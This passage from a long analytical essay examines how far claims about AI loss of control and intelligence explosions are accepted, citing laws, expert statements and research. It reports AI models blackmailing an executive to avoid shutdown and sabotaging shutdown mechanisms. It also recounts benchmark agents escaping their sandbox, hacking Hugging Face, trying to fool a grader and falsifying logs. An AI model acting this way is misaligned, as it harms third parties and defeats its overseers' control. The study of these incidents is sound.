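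The duties fit this cautious view. Developers set their own danger thresholds, write their own safety plans and then have to follow them. The states don't forbid companies to build a model that could cause a catastrophe. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The weakness of the laws is only modest evidence about what their supporters privately believe. A legislator who thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would want more than published plans and a yearly audit, but might still vote for them if nothing stronger could pass. Newsom's veto in 2024 shows that stronger bills can fail.

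Still, all three states have acted on the risk, and acting is the third of the four grades of endorsement. They did so without the federal government's support. Illinois went ahead despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process.

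According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord's controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or gaining access to systems "in unintended ways". The last item mildly describes a model acting outside its developer's control. None of the accounts of the accord's terms mentions extinction, a casualty threshold or a penalty. The stated aim is public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended".

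The accord uses the word "superintelligence" only in its title, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so its modest aim is less strange than it may seem. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order therefore extends the early writers' term to AI systems that people already use, and a signer of the accord doesn't have to accept those writers' claim about AI far exceeding the best humans.

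On paper, the accord is in some ways more demanding than California's law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit, and none of the three states requires a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord as not legally enforceable, so nobody can use it to take one of the six companies to court for skipping its outside audit in 2028. Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, Illinois's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a company that skips the audit required by state law, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

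The statutes also apply to every developer above their thresholds, whether or not it has promised anything. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps", so the accord could become the basis for a federal law.

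### Fear of misuse or fear of losing control

Someone could accept all these texts and still regard AI as a dangerous tool that criminals might use. Weapons of mass destruction come first in the state definition, and a terrorist can use an obedient model to make one. The second kind of conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, can also begin with a human criminal who starts an agent and leaves it running. Only the third, evading control, requires a model to escape someone's direction. SB 53's findings mention hacking and biological attacks before loss of control. New York's findings repeat California's sentence about catastrophic risks but leave out all three examples. A legislator who expects a clause about runaway AI never to apply also has little reason to keep it out of a definition.

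That last point is weaker than it looks, because other provisions on loss of control do place burdens on developers. Large developers in all three states must explain how they manage the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. An outside criminal can't easily misuse a model that the company has not released. An employee could, but the reference to circumventing oversight is about what the model itself might do.

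All three states count it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody is killed or injured. The states exclude tests designed to provoke such behaviour, which suggests the drafters knew that models sometimes deceive people in tests. Bostrom's paperclip machine also had reason to stop its overseers from interfering. Legislators have now accepted that an AI system might behave this way, but they have not accepted his theory of why it would.

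The European Commission was more direct, naming both easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "loss of control over the model" as systemic risks in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CalMatters reported that SB 53's supporters included several groups worried that AI could "go rogue". Fear of misuse can't explain the provisions on deception and oversight, though it may have won more votes.

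These provisions still imply much less than the strong claim about loss of control, which concerns a loss that people cannot readily reverse. Under the state laws, a model that evades control for ten minutes can cause a catastrophe even if its operators then switch it off permanently.

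## AI systems that escape human control

Legislators could list "evading control" as a danger without explaining why a machine would try to escape. The best-known explanation is that a machine built for a harmless purpose will resist its owners simply because resisting helps it do its job. This idea predates the systems it is now used to explain.

### The original argument

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set the argument out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argued, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

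1. The robot has a goal, winning at chess, and picks the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can foresee what will happen to itself as well as what will happen on the board.
3. A robot that is off wins no games, so it has a reason to stay on.
4. If programmers gave it a different goal, it would stop trying to win. Judged by its present goal that is a loss, so it has a reason to protect the goal from editing.
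5. More computing power, energy and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them.

The last three steps work just as well if the goal is curing a disease. Omohundro called the results "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them.

Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and then in his book, as the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, even making paperclips, because by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Under instrumental convergence, he expected some means to be useful for a wide range of final goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources.

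A simple calculation shows why "a wide range" is plausible. Suppose an agent's future can end in ten ways. It gets the first if its operators switch it off, and it can choose among the other nine if it stays on. If its goal is drawn at random, so that each ending is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that it can reach its favourite only by staying on and therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved theorems of this kind for agents that pursue their goals perfectly in certain simplified environments.

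This argument depends mostly on the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Developers don't choose goals that way, and they have strong incentives to train for the tenth case. Even with random goals, the result may be narrower than Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to work out which choices randomly selected desires would favour. He found a bias toward keeping one's desires, leaving less to chance and keeping options open, but none toward the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

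The risk also depends on the size of the goal. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, but one designed to make only ten seems to need few resources. Bostrom argued that the second machine might still go on gathering resources to check its count, because the probability that it had made ten would never reach 100 per cent. That follows if the machine is designed to maximise this probability, but not if it is designed to stop once the probability is high enough.

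### Three claims about disobedient machines

People who discuss this argument often run together three claims of very different strength:

- The occurrence claim: some AI systems sometimes act against their instructions.
- The training claim: the methods that developers now use tend to produce such behaviour.
- The convergence claim: nearly any sufficiently capable agent will seek power, whatever its goal.

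One well-documented case is enough to prove the occurrence claim. The training claim requires a comparison, such as between the same model early and late in training. The convergence claim covers systems that nobody has built yet, so experiments on present models can make it more or less believable but can't prove it. The early writers' argument depended only on the convergence claim. Developers may be able to correct particular training mistakes that cause bad behaviour, but a drive that comes with having any goals would return in each new system until somebody found a general way to counteract it.

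### Two laboratory studies

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions not to do this made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

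In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), the non-profit Palisade Research had models work through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message said that the machine would shut down if the model asked for another problem. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. The rate of sabotage varied widely between models and with the wording of the prompt, reaching 97% of runs in the most extreme condition.

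Both studies support the claim that the behaviour occurs. Neither followed a model through training, so they provide little evidence about where the behaviour comes from. The differences between models are weak evidence against the idea that capability alone produces it.

A common objection is that the researchers contrived these scenes. The blackmail scenario gave the model the means, a motive and a deadline, and left it few other ways to keep working. Palisade's set-up had a different weakness. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, thought the models might be confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they reworded the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's later experiments used clearer wording and still found some resistance, so confusion can't be the whole explanation,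 but it was probably a large part of it.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming AI with 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes using language. They argued that researchers in both cases relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects.

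Contrived tests may also understate the problem if models behave better when they recognize a test. In one of Anthropic's variations, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a routine benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The AI agents doing the tasks were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Without anyone scripting it, many of them found each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

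The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents at work. The records include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Investigators rely mainly on this text when they write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something.

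About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reported that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a similar message board on 27 June and decided the test could continue.

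OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority were on the board. But of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues found had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The incident is therefore closer to two independent observations than to 1,200.

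The agents' apparent motive was only to get credit for benchmark tasks they couldn't solve. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow the attack the agent has to carry out. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit it, because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never turned on.

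The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' more important aim was to learn how the grader worked, since many of them were already confident that their tasks had no solution. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. None of these three sources describes an agent that aimed to harm anyone or to escape permanently.

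The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they took part because the group's research might help them and because they tended to help their "peers". At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in falsifying the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful tests of this. When they gave a reason, it was to deceive the grader. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

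This is the strongest evidence so far for the occurrence claim, and it answers part of the complaint about contrived tests. No researcher deliberately tempted the agents, and the victim was a real company. But the conditions were unusual. The agents' assigned work was hacking, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block it, some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had far more time than customers' models usually get. OpenAI called it "an outlier scenario". In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of task came with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

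Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation's weaknesses at length. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made mistakes and interpreted the records too charitably. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI's account and the damage at Hugging Face also support the broad outline of events, but the more detailed claims about motive are less certain.

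### What training contributed

OpenAI also reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the attack. Developers train modern models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader misses cheating and scores it highly, training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

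In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social network, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and used that to change the time. The grader rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, as did cheating in general. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, increased sharply.

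This is the early-to-late comparison that the training claim requires, and the mechanism is easy to understand. It also suggests that the attack was less of an outlier than OpenAI's phrase implies, because the habits behind it had been growing for weeks in ordinary training. Still, the evidence covers one company's model, and that company collected it. The METR and Redwood investigation did not examine where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reported that METR has called for outside researchers to examine that question after incidents, including whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Until someone does this at several companies, the training claim is well supported for one model and plausible for others trained similarly.

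### Did the agents behave as Omohundro predicted?

The events of July 2026 seem at first to vindicate Omohundro and Bostrom. OpenAI's agents broke into other machines to pass a test, as Omohundro said a chess robot would do to win at chess. Along the way they collected passwords, computing power and administrator rights, which Bostrom would call resources, only as a means of passing the test.

The agents' behavior fits the prediction of self-preservation less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Others acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little working time left. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their passwords no longer worked and wrote that they would wait. A defender of instrumental convergence can explain all this, since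 under that thesis survival is valuable only as far as it serves the goal, and the goal here may have been the group's success. But if the thesis is compatible with agents both preserving and sacrificing themselves, then neither behavior gives it much support.

The larger difficulty is that the convergence claim is about agents with very different goals. These agents were copies of two models, trained by the same company and working on closely related tasks, and their training had rewarded breaking the rules. OpenAI's findings explain what they did without assuming a drive that all capable agents share. To test the convergence claim, researchers would need to see whether systems with varied goals and training, including some that had never been rewarded for breaking the rules, still reached for power. The incident makes the claim somewhat more believable because it shows that a trivial goal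 can lead a real system to acquire powers nobody gave it, but it is far from showing that this is true of "nearly any capable agent".

### What experts accept

The closest thing to a consensus text is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, five months before the attack. More than 100 experts wrote it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the report treats loss of control as a possible risk if future systems can evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown. It judges that current systems can't do these things well enough to cause a loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are, but the possible consequences justify preparing for them.

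The July agents did better on parts of that list than a reader in February might have expected. They kept up joint projects for days, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. They showed much less sign of resisting shutdown, and people stopped them. They acted outside human direction, but not irreversibly, so they met only half of the definition of loss of control.

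Experts can agree that the risk is real without having accepted, or even come across, the argument for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". If everyone answered both questions, more than half accepted the concern without knowing the name of the theory that originally supported it.

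Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such terms. He took this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but it may equally be that people who are already worried read about AI safety and learn the terms that way. The sample was small, and an engineer can easily see that a machine might work around its off switch without knowing what philosophers call this. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that Bostrom's argument had persuaded the field by early 2025, and most of these experts had come to the weak claim in some other way.

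### Warnings from Meta and the British government

By the end of 2026, senior people in industry and government were themselves warning about loss of control. The British government's science office, GO-Science, had already named the risk in June. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists "AI systems operating outside human control" among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in AI, and says the harms from AI could be "potentially even existential" if governments do nothing. However, the document gives no likelihoods and is marked as not being a statement of policy. In the autumn, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU in calling for measures to control the most advanced models, but Britain was not part of the group.

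The most surprising warning came from Meta, none of whose leaders had signed the 2023 statement. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He said the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that a good outcome probably required companies to leave their "default path".

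Wang's statement is much closer to the strong claim than anything in the state laws. He was talking about superintelligence, and he thought control would probably fail. But his prediction was conditional, and he said he strongly believed that a good future was possible. Unlike Omohundro, he argued that control would fail because the machines would be too fast and too clever for people to follow, whatever goals the machines had.

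The news that prompted Wang's warning was less certain than the warning sounded. He was reacting to a report that an Anthropic mathematician, working with Claude, believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified, and Outlook India reported only an improvement to a related result, with the hypothesis still unsolved. The warning also didn't mean that Meta had changed its position. *Meta AI chief warns of potential loss of human control* (Sunil, 2026) noted that the company had mostly been optimistic about AI and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected calls for a slowdown. Still, Wang had little obvious reason to frighten people about a technology that Meta was spending heavily to build, unless he hoped to make it sound powerful.

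Eight days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its experts believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham, a head of government, also warned of loss of control himself, and wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that humans must be able to step in when AI goes wrong. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasted this with President Trump's dismissal of the need for international guardrails.

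Wang, Burnham and the institute all worried about a gap between what AI can do and what people can supervise. Someone can share that worry and still reject instrumental convergence. A poorly supervised machine may cause a disaster through a simple error, or because its training rewarded the wrong thing, as OpenAI's training did.

The foreign-policy establishment now also talks about loss of control. *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published in December 2026 by the London think tank Chatham House, urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure "global guardrails to prevent the loss of control over increasingly powerful AI". It adds that Britain will need the support of the United States and China.

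## Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Of all the strong claims, the intelligence explosion has moved furthest towards acceptance. Alexandr Wang returned to the first step of the old argument when he warned about AI that improves itself without constraint. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) revive Good's term and urge governments to prepare for the event. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. However, they describe a slower explosion than Yudkowsky predicted in 2008, and they consider it possible, whereas Good was certain of it.

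### Good's argument

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that this assumes each AI can build a successor that is better than itself at building AI.

Repeated self-improvement doesn't by itself produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by one unit of ability, the next by half a unit, the next by a quarter, and so on. Each machine is better than the one that built it, but the total gain never exceeds two units, however long the process continues. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too quickly and the rounds of improvement must not take too long. Good's reasoning doesn't address either condition or give a timescale.

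His argument also requires a very capable machine at the start. Recent versions require only an AI that can do the work of AI researchers. This is a weaker requirement, because a system could be excellent at improving training methods but very poor at diplomacy.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom on speed

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks debating the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", in which one project's AI would pull away from everyone else's within weeks or hours. He reasoned that human scientists can't use their discoveries to rebuild their own brains, whereas an AI could use each improvement to itself to make further improvements. He also thought a few deep insights might matter a great deal, because fairly small changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that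 could go to the Moon.

Hanson mostly disputed the claim that an intelligence explosion would be local, with one project outrunning the rest of the world. He thought that progress comes from many small innovations, and that no single project would find enough of them to do this. Firms copy one another, trade, and hire one another's staff, so improvements spread. He still thought growth could accelerate sharply. It had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and another such change could have the world economy doubling every month or so.

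AI progress since then has been closer to what Hanson expected. It has come from many improvements in data, algorithms and chips at several competing companies. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the past few years as "rapid but largely steady". But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, because people have done most of the research, and he was predicting what would happen once they no longer did.

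In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long they would take. A fast transition would take minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He treated the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its ability. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly the difficulty grows.

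### The feedback model

Eth and Davidson turned a similar ratio into a quantity that researchers can try to measure in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems could do all the research and development (R&D) behind new AI systems while the number of computer chips stayed fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two further feedback loops, in chip technology and chip production. These are slower because a new chip factory takes years to build, while a company can deploy better software almost immediately.

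The software loop works like this:

1. AI systems doing research find a way to improve the software.
2. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones have gone.

Eth and Davidson give a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up as long as each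 doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

They express this condition with a single number, the returns to software research:

**r = doublings of software capacity ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort**

Cumulative effort means all the research ever done in the field. Growth accelerates if r is greater than 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is less than 1. In the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a month, which Eth and Davidson chose as an illustration.

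| Doubling of software | Fading case, r = 0.7 | Accelerating case, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 300 days | about 73 days |

Even the fading case would be eventful. Its first year would begin with systems already able to replace AI researchers. Eth and Davidson compare that year with the recent pace of AI progress, including the gains from more and better chips. The accelerating case would reach infinity on about day 81 if nothing ever changed, but nobody expects that, because r has to fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits.

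Acceleration depends on whether r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. The research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Most of these central estimates are above 1, but two of the three newer ranges extend well below it, one as far as 0.38.

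The estimates also depend on crude measurements. Researchers often measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, and gives an average researcher in 2012 the same weight as one in 2022. Most of the estimates also measure the efficiency of training a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one.

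### Computing power and training time

The historical data are also hard to interpret because computing power was growing the whole time. Researchers may have found better algorithms partly because they had more chips to experiment with. If so, the estimates of r are partly based on progress that would end if the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes values on both sides of the dividing line.

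How much limited computing power would slow self-improvement depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Millions of automated researchers would then have plenty of ideas but be unable to test most of them. If small experiments are informative enough, the obstacle largely disappears. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But a researcher who ran only small tests could have underrated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its gains are large when computing power is plentiful and fairly small when it isn't.

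Training also takes time. The longest runs can last three months or more, and a better AI researcher can't start work until its training ends. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion without preventing it, because more efficient methods can shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. But a company must then use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner, which leaves less for making the next model better.

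Ord doubts that the runs could keep getting shorter. He calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the "generation time" and proves that, if it has a minimum, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. This limit is absent from many economic models because they treat improvement as continuous.

Ord's result still allows for very fast growth. If each cycle of self-improvement took a month and doubled the software's capacity, a year would bring twelve doublings, or a 4,096-fold gain. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaces people, settle at a much faster steady rate once the cycles stopped getting shorter, and level off near some ceiling. The possible ceilings he lists include the limits of silicon chips and a shortage of training data, and some could stop the process long before it came close to perfect intelligence.

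### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers had supplied. He objected that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part can hold up a whole process, and that any kind of growth has physical limits. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

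The feedback model already includes the first of these obstacles, that ideas get harder to find. Everyone in this debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The argument from physical limits shows that an explosion must end but not where. Eth and Davidson reply that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, so there is little reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human ability.

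Thorstad's chess example depends on how chess ability is measured. The standard rating, Elo, is based on the logarithm of the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, but Ord observes that the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds themselves. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also raises a problem for his opponents, because anyone who claims that intelligence will grow explosively has to specify the scale they are using.

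Bottlenecks are a more serious problem, and nobody has good data on them. Thorstad's demand for evidence also seems fair against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, or Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours. It has less force against the weaker claim that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for, which needs much less support.

### What AI researchers think

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the argument several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes its 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal took part. Far fewer answered the question about this argument, because each participant saw only a random selection of the questions.

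Survey respondents rated how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems did nearly all research and development, AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". Roughly a tenth chose "quite likely" (81–100%), about a fifth "likely" (61–80%) and about a quarter "about even chance" (41–60%). Slightly under half chose "unlikely" (21–40%) or "quite unlikely" (0–20%), in similar numbers. The answers had changed little since 2016.

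By 2023, the intelligence explosion was neither fringe nor generally accepted among AI researchers. But the survey question was easy to agree with. It assumed that AI was already doing nearly all the research, so someone who expected that to take a century could still answer "quite likely". It also allowed up to five years for a tenfold acceleration, far longer than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking to each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could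 improve itself recursively.

However, people in 16 of the 25 interviews doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 people were worried about automated AI research while doubting an explosion. The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that automation would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner. That could happen without an explosion, even if progress only doubled in speed.

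Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in telling a brilliant idea from a decent one. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work and that their employers encouraged it. One PhD student said an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", much like the taboo Krueger had met earlier in his career.

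It is unclear whether company staff or academics are more reliable judges. Company staff see the newest systems first, and several had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But some interviewees pointed out that believers are more likely to take jobs at these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Academic culture rewards criticism, which may improve academics' judgement or just make them habitually sceptical.

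The sample probably leaned towards concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most didn't take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The definition given to participants also included "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which, according to Ord, human researchers are already producing. Participants could therefore agree that this might happen without agreeing with Good's stronger claim.

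### The September 2026 paper

A year later, some of the most senior people in the field put their names to the idea. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), all of them wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers and counts as a warning by individuals on the scale used here.

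Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". Part of their case is the size of the AI workforce that a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses very roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the number could be ten times lower or higher. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's do. Eth and Davidson warned that the first such systems might need so much computing power for each task that millions of copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

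The paper's main calculation uses the feedback model, with r at about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, roughly the current rate, progress becomes more than ten times as fast as today about 17 months after AI has fully automated the research. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

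The authors call the evidence mixed on computing power and indirect on tasks that are hard to automate, and they have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. The paper is also not fully independent of earlier work, because Eth and Davidson are co-authors and the central calculation follows their earlier approach. Hinton's and Bengio's names on the paper show that eminent scientists find the reasoning credible, but they don't add a new measurement of r.

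The table compares this version of the claim with its predecessors.

| Version | What sets it off | How fast | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity | Not stated | "Unquestionably", given the machine |
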